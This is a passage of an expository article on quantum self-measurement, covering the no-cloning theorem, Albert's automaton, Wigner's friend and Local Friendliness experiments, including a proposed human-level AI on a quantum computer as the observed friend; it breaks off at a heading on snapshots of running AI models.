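1. It must copy the two ordinary bit values, so it turns $|00\rangle$ into $|00\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$ into $|11\rangle$.
2. By linearity, it turns a first qubit in the superposition $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, together with the blank, into $a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle$.
3. Two real copies would be in the state $(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)$, which multiplies out to $a^2|00\rangle + ab|01\rangle + ab|10\rangle + b^2|11\rangle$.
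4. The result in line 2 has no $|01\rangle$ or $|10\rangle$ term, so it matches line 3 only if $ab = 0$. The first qubit then held a plain 0 or 1 and was not in a superposition.

Because quantum evolution is linear, a machine that correctly copies a qubit in state |0⟩ or |1⟩ turns the superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two true copies would also have |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms. With equal weights, the machine's two qubits always give the same result when measured in the 0/1 basis, whereas two true copies would disagree half the time. Adding components to the machine doesn't help, because the output still lacks the |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms.

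The machine in line 1 works perfectly on 0 and 1. Another machine could copy the superpositions $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, but it would entangle a 0 or 1 with the blank. Whether one machine can copy two given states depends on their overlap, written $\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle$, which is 0 if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty and 1 if they are identical. The overlap stays the same as an isolated system evolves, and the overlaps of separate systems multiply. If a machine copies two states with overlap $x$, the overlap is $x$ before the copying and $x^2$ after it. These must be equal, so $x$ is 0 or 1, and a single machine can copy two different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable.

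Ordinary computer memory can be duplicated because a circuit can tell a stored 0 from a stored 1 almost without error, and the copy doesn't have to match the original's microstate. The circuit could not, in general, reproduce that microstate, because of the no-cloning theorem.

Rough copies of a quantum state are possible. Adami cites the "optimal cloning machines" that Nicolas Gisin and Serge Massar described in 1997, which copy as accurately as quantum mechanics allows. The best machine makes two qubits from one, and each passes a test for the original state five times out of six. A system can also move its state elsewhere, as in the particle observer's swap. *Quantum Measurement, a coherent description* gives a quantum example in which an electron and a one-bit memory exchange states.

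The theorem depends on the laws of quantum evolution. Deutsch (1991) describes a hypothetical case in which these laws may fail near a closed timelike line (a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past). It would then be possible to clone a quantum system and to measure its state.

Unlike the counting argument, the no-cloning theorem holds however much blank memory is available. It applies equally to external and internal observers, so it limits copying in general, not just self-copying.

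### Finding the state of a single system

Busch (1996), in *Is the quantum state (an) observable?*, reviews proofs that no measurement, or sequence of measurements, on a single system can determine which state it was in. A system therefore can't measure itself to obtain a written description of its state, although anyone could copy such a description if it existed.

To identify a state $\varphi$ and rule out another state $\psi$, a device needs a lamp that always lights for $\varphi$ and never lights for $\psi$. Quantum theory represents the lighting of the lamp by an operator $E$, and its probability in state $\varphi$ is $\langle\varphi|E\varphi\rangle$. If the lamp is certain to light for $\varphi$, then $E\varphi = \varphi$. If it never lights for $\psi$, then $E\psi = 0$. It follows that

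$$\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle = \langle E\varphi|\psi\rangle = \langle\varphi|E\psi\rangle = 0.$$

The device can therefore distinguish the two states with certainty only if they do not overlap. Busch points out that amplifying or cloning the state and then measuring the result is itself a measurement, so the same proof covers it.

A device can still make a good guess. If a system is equally likely to be in either of two states, the best possible chance of naming the right one is

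$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \sqrt{1 - |\langle\varphi|\psi\rangle|^2}\,\right].$$

If an electron's spin is equally likely to point along either of two perpendicular directions, a device that always names one of them can be right at most about 85 per cent of the time. Another kind of device never names the wrong direction but sometimes gives no answer. It can succeed at most about 29 per cent of the time.

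Measuring the same system repeatedly doesn't overcome this limit, because the first measurement changes the state. Svozil connects the limits of quantum self-inspection with the exchange of energy in discrete quanta, which means the disturbance can't be made arbitrarily small, as it could be classically. Busch discusses a scheme in which a second measurement sometimes reverses the change made by the first, so that the experimenter can start again with the original state. But a result that leaves every possible state unchanged must be equally likely for every state, so a successful reversal erases whatever the first measurement had revealed.

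If the state of a single quantum system could be determined, people in distant laboratories could use a pair of entangled particles to signal faster than light. Measuring one particle leaves the other in a definite state of its own, whereas without the measurement the second particle remains entangled. Someone who could identify the second particle's state would therefore know at once whether a colleague had measured the first. Busch analyzes a version in which the colleague chooses between measuring spin along $x$ and along $y$. The chance of correctly guessing the choice from the second particle is exactly one half.

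If a source produces thousands of qubits in the same state, an experimenter can determine that state by measuring some of them along each of three perpendicular directions and averaging the results for each direction. With 10,000 qubits per direction, the estimated probabilities are typically within half a percentage point of the true values. Reading only the bit would not distinguish $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ from $(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, because both give 0 half the time. Busch notes that a single kind of measurement can supply all the statistics needed, but only if it is unsharp.

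A system measuring its own present state has only one copy of that state, and it can't make more because an unknown quantum state can't be cloned.

### Preparing a state again from a recipe

A system can return to an earlier quantum state if there is a recipe for producing that state. Busch describes the simplest way to prepare a known state, which is to make a repeatable measurement and keep only the systems that give the desired result. A quantum computer usually sets all its qubits to 0 and then applies a known list of gates. The list is classical text, so the computer could store copies of it among its own bits and use one to prepare the same state again.

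The recipe can also be far shorter than a description of the state. Writing out a general state of 50 qubits takes $2^{50}$ numbers, about a quadrillion, but a list of 1,000 gates fits on a few pages.

A known state is easy to check, too. The computer undoes the gates in reverse order and checks that every qubit has returned to 0. A correct state always passes, and running the gates forwards again restores it. A wrong state may still pass, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its overlap with the expected state.

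A recipe records how the system was prepared, so it gives the present state only if nothing else has acted on the system since. If the computer takes in a qubit from elsewhere in an unknown state, no list of its own gates will reproduce that qubit. Recipes can also fail when measurement results are random, because a rerun may give different results. To reproduce a particular sequence of 50 even-chance results by repetition alone, the computer would need about $2^{50}$ attempts on average.

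### Albert's automaton

The philosopher of physics David Albert seemed to find that a quantum system could learn something about itself that no external observer could. He presented the idea in two papers, *On Quantum-Mechanical Automata* (1983) and *A Quantum-Mechanical Automaton* (1987), and returned to it in *Self-Measurement*, a chapter of his 1992 book *Quantum Mechanics and Experience*.

The argument concerns incompatible quantities, such as position and momentum. Albert and Loewer explain in *Two No Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory* that a system with a definite value of one has no definite value of the other. According to what Park and Margenau (1968) call the orthodox answer, nobody can measure both at once on a single system.

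Yurov's *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* restates Albert's 1983 argument in general notation. Three qubits are enough to illustrate it: a particle, which may be one of the automaton's own components, and two memories. Let $Z$ be the particle's bit, and let $B$ be the joint quantity from Mayburov's example, which is +1 in the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and −1 in $(|00\rangle - |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$.

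1. The particle starts in the superposition $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, and both memories are blank.
2. The automaton measures $Z$ by applying a controlled-NOT gate from the particle to the first memory. The two are now in the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, so any later reading of the particle is certain to agree with the first memory.
3. In this state, $B$ is definitely +1.
4. The automaton measures $B$ and records the result in its second memory. It can do this by undoing the gate from line 2, recording whether the particle is in the plus or the minus superposition, and applying the gate again. Because $B$ already had a definite value, the measurement leaves the particle and the first memory as they were.

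The first memory now correctly predicts $Z$ and the second correctly predicts $B$, although $Z$ and $B$ are incompatible. Each run can test only one prediction, because reading the bit makes the value of $B$ random. But over many runs, an experimenter who tested $Z$ in half and $B$ in the other half would never find a mistake.

An external observer who tried this would fail, because copying the particle's bit into an outside memory produces the three-way entangled state $(|000\rangle + |111\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, and measuring $B$ on the first two qubits of that state gives +1 or −1 at random.

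Albert's general argument uses the error of each prediction, meaning the recorded value minus the actual one. Call the records $G_Z$ and $G_B$, so that the errors are $E_Z = G_Z - Z$ and $E_B = G_B - B$. If the records are outside the pair, they commute with $Z$, with $B$ and with each other, and

$$E_Z E_B - E_B E_Z = ZB - BZ.$$

If both errors were certain to be zero, the left side would give zero when applied to the state. The right side doesn't give zero for any combination of $|00\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$, so at least one prediction must be unreliable. For the automaton, $G_Z$ is the first memory, which is one of the two things that $B$ describes. It therefore doesn't commute with $B$, and the equation gains a term:

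$$E_Z E_B - E_B E_Z = (ZB - BZ) - (G_Z B - B G_Z).$$

In this example the two brackets are equal and cancel, so both errors can be zero.

The automaton can't share its advantage. Sending the contents of its first memory to someone else would produce the same three-way entanglement and spoil the prediction of $B$. Making a backup of that memory inside the automaton would spoil it too. The automaton can copy the "+1" in its second memory any number of times without this problem.

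Albert's result assumes that measurement is an ordinary quantum interaction, so an automaton can measure something without collapsing a superposition to one outcome. On the older view that measurement does cause collapse, line 2 would leave the pair in either $|00\rangle$ or $|11\rangle$. Measuring $B$ would then give a random result, and afterwards the particle and the first memory might both show a different bit from before.

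### Can it know both values?

In *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998), the philosopher Bradley Monton objects to the usual conclusion from Albert's example. He accepts that the automaton can predict and measure the values of both quantities but argues that it can't know both values at the same time. Albert does not seem to have published a reply, and Yurov restates the 1983 argument without discussing the objection.

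The three-qubit example gives some support to Monton's distinction. A zero error in $Z$ means that the first memory and the particle agree, but not that they have a particular value. Busch calls a quantity indeterminate when a system is in a superposition of its different values. By that standard, the particle's bit and the first memory are both indeterminate after line 4, even though they are guaranteed to agree.

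A defender of Albert could adopt an interpretation in which the memory has definite contents without a collapse. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have exact positions, so a memory made of particles could show a definite 0 or 1 while $B$ was still +1. In the many-worlds interpretation, one branch contains an automaton that has read 0 and another contains one that has read 1, while $B$ describes the two branches together. Each automaton would then have a value of $Z$ to know. Physicists have not agreed on any of these interpretations, and the basic quantum calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

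Even with a definite value in each memory, the automaton would have trouble using the two values together. Suppose it lights a lamp only if the first memory shows 0 and the second shows +1. The lamp depends on $Z$, so it becomes entangled with the pair and the prediction of $B$ is no longer reliable. The same happens if the automaton writes both values on one line of a log. It could restore the prediction by reversing the lamp or erasing the entry, but that would destroy the combined record.

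(There is an easy way to hold both values if they may belong to different times. Anyone can prepare the pair with $B$ = +1 at noon and find $Z$ = 0 a minute later. Each record is correct for its own moment, but by 12:01 the value of $B$ is no longer definite.)

It also matters that the second memory is not part of the pair it measures. If it were in another building, connected by the same gates, the automaton would have a record of $Z$ and an external observer would have a record of $B$, which nobody would find paradoxical. Albert's version has the same physical states and differs only in that he counts both memories as parts of one observer. That observer has both records if a record requires only a correlation, but Monton seems to be right if knowing two things at once requires being able to combine them. Both sides can accept every step of the calculation, so their disagreement is about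 what counts as knowledge.

### Later treatments of self-measurement

Albert's result seems to contradict Mayburov's argument that an observer can't measure $B$ on itself. Mayburov adds that an observer can observe only quantities for which it has a suitable internal instrument. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* likewise limits an observer's description of itself to its internal quantities, which would exclude $B$ because $B$ also involves the particle.

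This is a reasonable account of an observer whose only instrument is the first memory. Albert's automaton has a second memory connected to both the particle and the first memory, which quantum theory allows. Recording a quantity that also involved the second memory would require a third memory, and so on. The automaton always has some part that it isn't measuring, much like the system of monitors that Fields and colleagues considered.

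Hansen and Wolf compare self-measurement with a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, in which one observer measures a friend who has just made a measurement. They write that someone who measures their own state acts "as if Wigner had been his own friend". Their doubt about treating a symbol for a state as an experience also applies to Albert's case. The equations show that a memory and a particle agree, but saying that the automaton has observed a value requires a further assumption.

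Control systems for quantum devices increasingly include modules that predict results. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Sajad Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) ask whether a platform that analyses itself could predict all its own experimental outcomes. They start from a proof by Wolpert that universal self-prediction is impossible. Albert's automaton does not contradict this proof, because it correctly predicts only two chosen quantities after a particular preparation.

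### How Albert's result fits with Breuer's

Albert's automaton doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem, because it can't distinguish all the states of the whole it belongs to. Suppose the second memory shows +1 but the particle and the first memory are in the state $(|00\rangle - |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, perhaps because of a stray disturbance. The joint state of the two memories is the same as after a correct measurement, but the record of $B$ is wrong. The automaton can't detect this error from its memories alone. The record's accuracy depends on the blank starting state and on the gates having worked.

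The automaton conflicts with one reading of Breuer's corollary that no observer can measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system. Its second memory records such a correlation, between the particle and the first memory. After a successful measurement, the second memory shows +1 for the plus superposition and −1 for the minus one, so the automaton as a whole can distinguish the two. This is compatible with the theorem, because the automaton's own state differs between them. The corollary therefore holds if it means that an observer cannot measure all its correlations with the outside, but is too strong if it means that an observer with several parts cannot measure any.

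The automaton also needs to know in advance which quantity to measure. If the particle starts in $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ with unequal weights, the pair ends up in $a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle$, and $B$ generally has no definite value. Measuring it would give a random result and change the pair's state. Some other joint quantity has a definite value in that state, but the automaton would have to know $a$ and $b$ to choose it, and by Busch's argument it cannot find them by measuring a single particle. If it already knows them from a recipe, it can work out the state of the particle and both memories without measuring anything, as could an external observer with the same recipe.

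## AI programs as the observed observer in Wigner's friend experiments

Albert's automaton measured a joint property of a particle and one of its own memories. In a thought experiment Wigner published in 1961, someone outside makes that kind of measurement on a person. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner treats the particle, the instruments and the friend as one quantum system. Physicists have since developed the thought experiment into a theorem that experiments can test, and some propose to run the full test with an AI program on a quantum computer as the friend.

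### Wigner's friend and Deutsch's note

Textbook quantum theory has one rule for isolated systems, which evolve reversibly, and another for measured systems, which collapse to a single result. Suppose a particle starts in $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. The friend measures it, sees 0, and concludes from the collapse rule that the particle is now in $|0\rangle$. Wigner applies the rule for isolated systems to the whole laboratory and gets $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, where the first digit in each term stands for the particle and the second for the friend. In that state the friend has no definite result.

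The two descriptions predict different results. *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* (Bong, Utreras-Alarcón et al., 2019) considers a Wigner who can control everything in the laboratory and who tests whether the laboratory is in the entangled state. The answer is always yes if Wigner's description is right, but yes only half the time if the friend's measurement collapsed the state.

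Wigner found his own description absurd because it implied that his friend "was in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner asked about the result. He was unwilling to deny his friend's consciousness, so he concluded that the linear equations of quantum theory fail for conscious beings. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) remark in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* that this argument lacked the rigour of a theorem.

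In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version in which the friend is an artificial intelligence running on quantum hardware and leaves a note:

1. The friend measures the particle, which puts the particle and the friend's memory in $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The friend writes a note confirming that it has seen one definite result, but not which. The wording is the same whether the memory holds 0 or 1, so the note is not entangled with anything and can leave the laboratory.
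3. Wigner reverses the measurement. The particle returns to $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and the memory to blank, but the note remains.
4. Wigner tests whether the particle is in that superposition. If nothing collapsed, it passes every time. If the friend's observation caused a collapse, it passes half the time, and the chance of ten passes in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

A note that named the result would spoil the test because it would be another copy of the bit. After the reversal, the particle would still be entangled with the note, so the particle would pass only half the time even if nothing had collapsed.

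### What the friend can record about itself

While the laboratory is sealed, the friend's memory accurately records the particle. But because of Breuer's subjective decoherence, the friend cannot tell from its memory whether it is part of a superposition or an ordinary mixture.

In ordinary decoherence, light and air molecules carry information about a superposition into the surroundings until nobody can detect the superposition in practice. In a Wigner's friend experiment, no information escapes from the sealed laboratory, so Wigner can still detect the superposition and only the friend cannot.

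Deutsch's note, in which the friend honestly reports seeing a single result, does not help the friend find out whether a collapse took place. A friend whose memory holds either a definite 0 or a definite 1 would write the same note. Because quantum evolution is linear, a friend in a superposition of the two would write it too.

If Wigner tests for the entangled state and finds it, he can tell the friend without disturbing anything, because the message does not depend on the friend's result. The friend would then hold the same two records as Albert's automaton.

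An exact reversal removes the friend's result by returning every part of its memory to its earlier condition, as if it had never made the measurement. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024) note in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* that a reversed friend cannot be aware of its earlier result, or even of having been reversed. In Deutsch's version, however, the friend could later read its own note and learn that it had once seen something.

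Wigner, the outside experimenter, has to reverse everything that depends on the friend's result, not just the friend's memory of it. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) describes friends that are quantum computers, programmed much like chess computers, which announce their conclusions through a loudspeaker. If an announcement depends on the result, Wigner has to reverse that too.

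Nobody can yet control a laboratory this way, but such control would be powerful. In *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (2026), the friend only rearranges bits according to instructions, which is not enough to run every ordinary program. Wigner can still carry out any quantum computation by repeatedly sending in superpositions of different instructions, even though the friend's own operations are ordinary and deterministic.

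### The Local Friendliness theorem

Deutsch's test could show that nothing collapsed, but the friend might still have had a single result. In Bohm's theory, for instance, the memory holds one definite value and the particle still passes the test every time. Bong and colleagues proved a theorem about what else one must accept if every observer has a single result.

Wiseman and colleagues use a simple version with one friend, Charlie, who is inside Alice's laboratory. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Charlie and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his particle and records a result $c$, which is +1 or −1. Alice then chooses at random between two procedures:

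- **Ask.** She opens the laboratory, asks Charlie for his result and adopts it as her own result, $A_1$.
- **Reverse.** She undoes Charlie's measurement and measures the particle herself along a different direction, which gives $A_2$.

Bob also chooses at random between two directions, which give $B_1$ or $B_2$. Every result is +1 or −1.

The theorem makes two assumptions, together called Local Friendliness. *Absoluteness of Observed Events* means that an observed event is a single real event and does not exist only relative to some observer. *Local Agency* means that a randomly made choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. (Bong and colleagues originally split Local Agency in two: choices do not depend on earlier events in the experiment, and they do not influence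 distant results.)

From these assumptions it follows that

$$-\langle A_1B_1\rangle + \langle A_1B_2\rangle - \langle A_2B_1\rangle - \langle A_2B_2\rangle \le 2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average of a product over many runs. A short proof goes as follows:

1. By Absoluteness of Observed Events, $c$ has a value in every run, including the runs in which Alice reverses Charlie's measurement.
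2. By Local Agency, Alice's choice makes no difference to how $c$ is correlated with Bob's result. When she asks, $A_1$ equals $c$. So in the runs where she reverses, the averages of $cB_1$ and $cB_2$ are the same as $\langle A_1B_1\rangle$ and $\langle A_1B_2\rangle$.
3. The terms containing $B_1$ therefore combine into the average of $-(c + A_2)B_1$, and those containing $B_2$ into the average of $(c - A_2)B_2$. In a run where $c$ and $A_2$ agree, $-(c + A_2)B_1$ is at most 2 and $(c - A_2)B_2$ is 0. In a run where they differ, $-(c + A_2)B_1$ is 0 and $(c - A_2)B_2$ is at most 2.
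4. By Local Agency, Bob's choice makes no difference to how often $c$ and $A_2$ agree. If they agree in a fraction $f$ of the runs, the total is at most $2f + 2(1 - f) = 2$.

The proof does not use quantum theory. But if Charlie and his laboratory obey quantum theory, and Alice can reverse his measurement, each of the four terms contributes $1/\sqrt{2}$ for suitable directions. The total is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, so at least one of the assumptions would have to be false. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) says the theorem is as rigorous as Bell's.

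Bell's theorem concerns entangled particles without any friend and needs an assumption beyond those of Local Friendliness, such as that hidden properties fix every result in advance. A violation of Local Friendliness would therefore rule out more than a Bell violation does. With two measurement choices on each side, the Local Friendliness inequality has the same form as Bell's, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that their limits differ once each side has three. Some results then violate a Bell inequality while satisfying every Local Friendliness inequality.

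Line 1 of the proof applies only if Charlie is an observer. Someone who denies that Charlie is one can accept any measured violation and still keep both assumptions.

### Photons and small quantum circuits as friends

Bong and colleagues used the path of a photon as the friend. They produced pairs of photons with entangled polarisations and sent each photon through a crystal that directed it onto one of two paths depending on its polarisation, so the path recorded the polarisation. To read the friend's record, they inserted a mirror and detected which path the photon was on. To reverse the friend's measurement, they removed the mirror so that a second crystal recombined the paths, and then measured the polarisation along another direction.

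The experiment used two friends and three choices of measurement on each side, which gives 932 Local Friendliness inequalities. It typically recorded about 91,000 photon pairs for each combination of choices, and the proportion of entangled pairs was varied. At 80 per cent, the photons violated a Bell inequality but none of the Local Friendliness inequalities. At 87 per cent, they violated a Local Friendliness inequality too.

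Few people would call a photon's path an observer, because it has only two possible states and does nothing with its record. Bong and colleagues call the experiment a proof of principle and acknowledge that the two sides were too close together to rule out ordinary signals between them.

Zeng and colleagues used quantum computers to test larger friends, which they rated by "branch factor", the number of elementary operations needed to turn the friend's two memory states into each other minus the number needed to tell them apart. An operation on two qubits counts double. A high value means that the two records are easy to tell apart but hard to recombine, as they would be for a person. If the friend consists of $n$ qubits that all read 0 or all read 1, turning one state into the other takes $n$ operations and telling them apart takes one, so the branch factor is $n - 1$. A friend that is just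 a photon's path scores 0. They report violations at branch factors up to 16, or 17 qubits.

These friends were larger than the photon's path but no more capable, because all 17 qubits repeated the same bit. The branch factor is also a doubtful guide to what counts as an observer. Under Zeng and colleagues' formula, a ten-qubit friend would score above 116,000 if one of its two memory states were a random quantum state, but it would be no better at observing. They also note that error-correcting codes score badly, yet any large quantum program would need them.

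Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, tried to make the friend do something with its record. They ran four small circuits on an IBM quantum processor. The last column shows how far each one exceeded the bound of 2, where the most that quantum theory allows is 0.828:

| Friend | What it does with the recorded bit | Amount above the bound |
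|---|---|---|
| Reflex Agent | Sets a switch to match it | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing Agent | Predicts the same bit at the next reading | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Always-3/4 Agent | Ignores it and stakes 3/4 | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
| Betting Agent | Stakes 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the bit | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

The Betting Agent has two memory qubits, and two more serve as its wallet. It works like this:

1. The circuit copies the particle's bit into the first memory qubit.
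2. If the bit is 0, the stake stays at 1/4. If it is 1, the circuit raises the stake to 3/4.
3. A known rotation changes the particle so that a new reading has a 75 per cent chance of matching the old one.
4. The circuit copies the particle's new bit into the second memory qubit and pays 1 into the wallet if that bit is 1.

The stake always equals the chance of winning, the lowest stake the rules allow, so the agent breaks even on average. An agent that always stakes 3/4 loses an average of 1/4 per game.

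When Alice chose "reverse", the processor ran all these steps backwards, including the bet, before measuring the particle. Those runs contain no completed bet, so Laux and Cavalcanti could judge the agents' behaviour only in the runs where Alice asked. In those runs, the Guessing Agent was right 71.5 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 75 per cent. The Betting Agent's payout bit did not match its recorded result about 18 per cent of the time.

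The violation was smaller for the more elaborate agents, as one would expect from noise. In runs where Alice performed the reversal, the Reflex Agent needed five two-qubit gates and the Betting Agent nine. Laux and Cavalcanti point out that they cannot use their data to separate the effect of noise from a possible effect of the agent's complexity.

Even the Betting Agent is hardly an observer. The experimenters worked out the probabilities and built the betting rule into the gates, so the circuit calculates nothing about quantum theory while it runs. Laux and Cavalcanti do not claim that it is equivalent to a human observer. The test also had practical gaps. Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, but a proper test of the longest circuit would need them about 1.8 kilometres apart. Other qubits on that chip made the choices that were supposed to be independent.

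### A friend with thoughts

Wiseman and colleagues wanted a friend that most people would accept, in an experiment that might one day be possible. Nobody knows how to reverse a human being, so they propose a human-level AI program on a quantum computer, which Wiseman and colleagues name QUALL-E. Their new theorem avoids the word "observer" and refers to thoughts, which they consider less controversial than consciousness. It shows that six assumptions cannot all be true. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) gives short wordings for them, and Wiseman and colleagues match each one with an approach to quantum theory that rejects it:

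| Assumption | Content | Approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | As in the earlier theorem | Hidden variables |
| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on a physical process in a brain or other processor, within a bounded region of space and time | Many worlds with a single mind for each observer |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are absolutely real | Events relative to observers or branches |
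| Friendliness | If another party shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine | Spontaneous collapse |
| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run a human-level AI in practice | Roger Penrose's view that the human mind is not computable |
| Universal quantum computing | Very large and very fast quantum computers are possible | The view that thinking causes collapse |

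Three assumptions, Physical Supervenience, Ego Absolutism and Friendliness, together replace Absoluteness of Observed Events. Under Ego Absolutism, Alice's own thoughts are real, and Friendliness extends this to the thoughts QUALL-E reports. Physical Supervenience gives QUALL-E's thought a place and a time, which it must have for Local Agency to apply to it.

In the protocol with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the AI program QUALL-E takes Charlie's part. It receives one qubit of an entangled pair and forms a thought about the qubit's value. Alice then either asks QUALL-E what the value was or reverses the entire computation, including the thought. The program has to run reversibly, which Bennett's method allows in principle, and the computer must not leak any trace of the result while it runs.

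The experiment would need about $10^{19}$ logical qubits and a sequence of $10^{14}$ operations, according to an estimate by Wiseman and colleagues that Zeng and colleagues cite. Each logical qubit is protected by error correction and usually takes many physical qubits. The IBM processor that Laux and Cavalcanti used has 156 physical qubits.

The required speed is just as hard to achieve. Alice has to finish before a light signal from Bob's choice could reach her, so a slower computer means Bob must be farther away. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, gives their separation as at least the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Light covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, which leaves roughly $10^{-14}$ seconds for each operation. At a million operations a second, the sequence would take about three years, and Bob would have to be about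 three light-years away.

The NASA study by Rieffel and others suggests that a large enough quantum computer and a human-level AI both appear feasible within decades. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Laux and Cavalcanti note that AI has advanced remarkably since the proposal, while quantum computers still fall far short of what the experiment needs. Given that gap, the more pessimistic judgement seems better for the quantum computer.

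### Which assumption to give up

Several interpretations deny that observed events are absolute. In relational quantum mechanics, Charlie's result is a fact relative to Charlie and need not be a fact for Alice until she interacts with him. QBism treats a measurement result as an experience of the agent who makes the measurement. Cavalcanti calls these separate realities "Wigner bubbles", according to Zeng and colleagues. *Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) notes that people with such views tend to reject what the newer theorem calls Ego Absolutism.

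Alice and Charlie still do not openly disagree, because whenever she asks him for his result, she gets the one he recorded. But in the runs where she reverses him, his result may not be a fact for anyone else, even though he would have reported it with complete confidence just before the reversal.

The many-worlds interpretation also gives up absolute events. It makes the reversal easier to picture, because Alice brings the branches with Charlie's two results back together. Deutsch intended his test to support this interpretation, in which the friend's note is true in both branches. But the test would rule out only a collapse at the friend's measurement, and hidden-variable theories predict the same results as many worlds.

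Bohm's theory keeps a single absolute result for Charlie but gives up locality, since a choice made in one place can instantly affect distant events. Other proposals let the choices depend on hidden facts about the particles, or let later choices influence earlier events. Bong and colleagues note that no theory of either kind yet reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Collapse theories change quantum mechanics so that large superpositions do not last. If collapse always happens before a result reaches a real observer, no experiment with one as the friend will violate the inequality. The experiments so far are consistent with this, since such theories allow photons and small circuits to remain in superposition. Experiments with progressively larger friends could support a collapse theory if the violations stopped at some size and noise did not explain why.

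An AI friend would be awkward for collapse theories. If collapse depends on how much matter is in two places at once, and a quantum computer keeps this amount small, QUALL-E could report thoughts like a person's without any collapse. A defender of collapse would then have to say that the reports did not express real thoughts, which is why Wiseman and colleagues associate collapse theories with rejecting Friendliness.

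A popular view is that quantum theory "needs no interpretation", a phrase from a 2000 article by Christopher Fuchs and Asher Peres. Wiseman and colleagues argue that their theorem excludes this view, because it involves rejecting none of the theorem's six assumptions, which can't all be true.

### Can a reversible program be an observer?

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the subject of such an experiment would still be like a human being. He explores the speculative idea that human freedom depends on microscopic facts that nobody can learn well enough even to assign them probabilities. An experimenter who could put someone in a superposition and reverse it would need complete control over those facts, so during the experiment the subject would be a "mechanistic" system, much like a large quantum computer. Aaronson admits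 that this position sounds crazy, and notes that anything we would now recognise as human probably can't avoid ordinary decoherence.

One could accept Aaronson's point about decoherence without the rest of his picture, and hold that a result counts as observed only when its traces have spread too widely for anyone to gather them up again. A reversible friend would then never be an observer, and the theorem would not apply. This view is consistent, but it has an odd consequence for an AI program that gives exactly the same answers on ordinary hardware as on the quantum computer. The program would be an observer only on the ordinary hardware, because that hardware leaks heat and traces of its results.

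Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, finds a gap in the newer theorem. Its proof needs an extra assumption that the number of thinking agents does not vary between phases of the experiment. If QUALL-E's hardware supported two thinkers while it was in a superposition, one for each result, and only one thinker otherwise, the proof would have no single value $c$ to use. Kent argues that such variation could arise naturally, even in versions of quantum theory with only one world.

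Kent also questions whether human-level ability is the right test. Wigner's original worry was about consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues chose thoughts partly to avoid arguments about it, but Kent argues that their reasons justify their assumptions only if the thoughts are conscious. This seems a fair objection to Ego Absolutism and Friendliness. I can be sure that my thoughts are real because I experience them, but a program's high score on cognitive tasks doesn't establish that it experiences anything.

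### The friend's record and the friend's self-knowledge

The Local Friendliness theorem concerns whether Charlie's result is a fact for everyone. Unlike Breuer's theorem, it does not limit how much Charlie can find out about himself. The proof even relies on Charlie having an accurate record of his result, since Alice adopts it as her own result whenever she asks him.

Bennett's reversible computer, which is classical, also loses the record of its history when it runs backwards. We know the numbers it passed through had definite values, because an engineer could have copied them at any point without changing the final answer.

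If a single qubit outside the laboratory kept a copy of Charlie's result $c$ in the runs where Alice reverses, the particle would stay entangled with that qubit. For the directions that Laux and Cavalcanti used, the averages $\langle A_2B_1\rangle$ and $\langle A_2B_2\rangle$ would then both drop to zero, and the total would fall from 2.83 to 1.41, below the bound of 2. An experimenter therefore cannot both keep a record of what Charlie saw in the reversed runs and observe the violation.

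## Snapshots of running computers and AI models

Copying the bits of an ordinary computer doesn't change them, whereas an outside copy of Charlie's result would have ruined the experiment on him. Engineers routinely save the complete logical state of running programs, including AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The saved copy is called a snapshot, and it is also a checkpoint if a program or training run can resume from it.

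### Pausing a process and copying its memory

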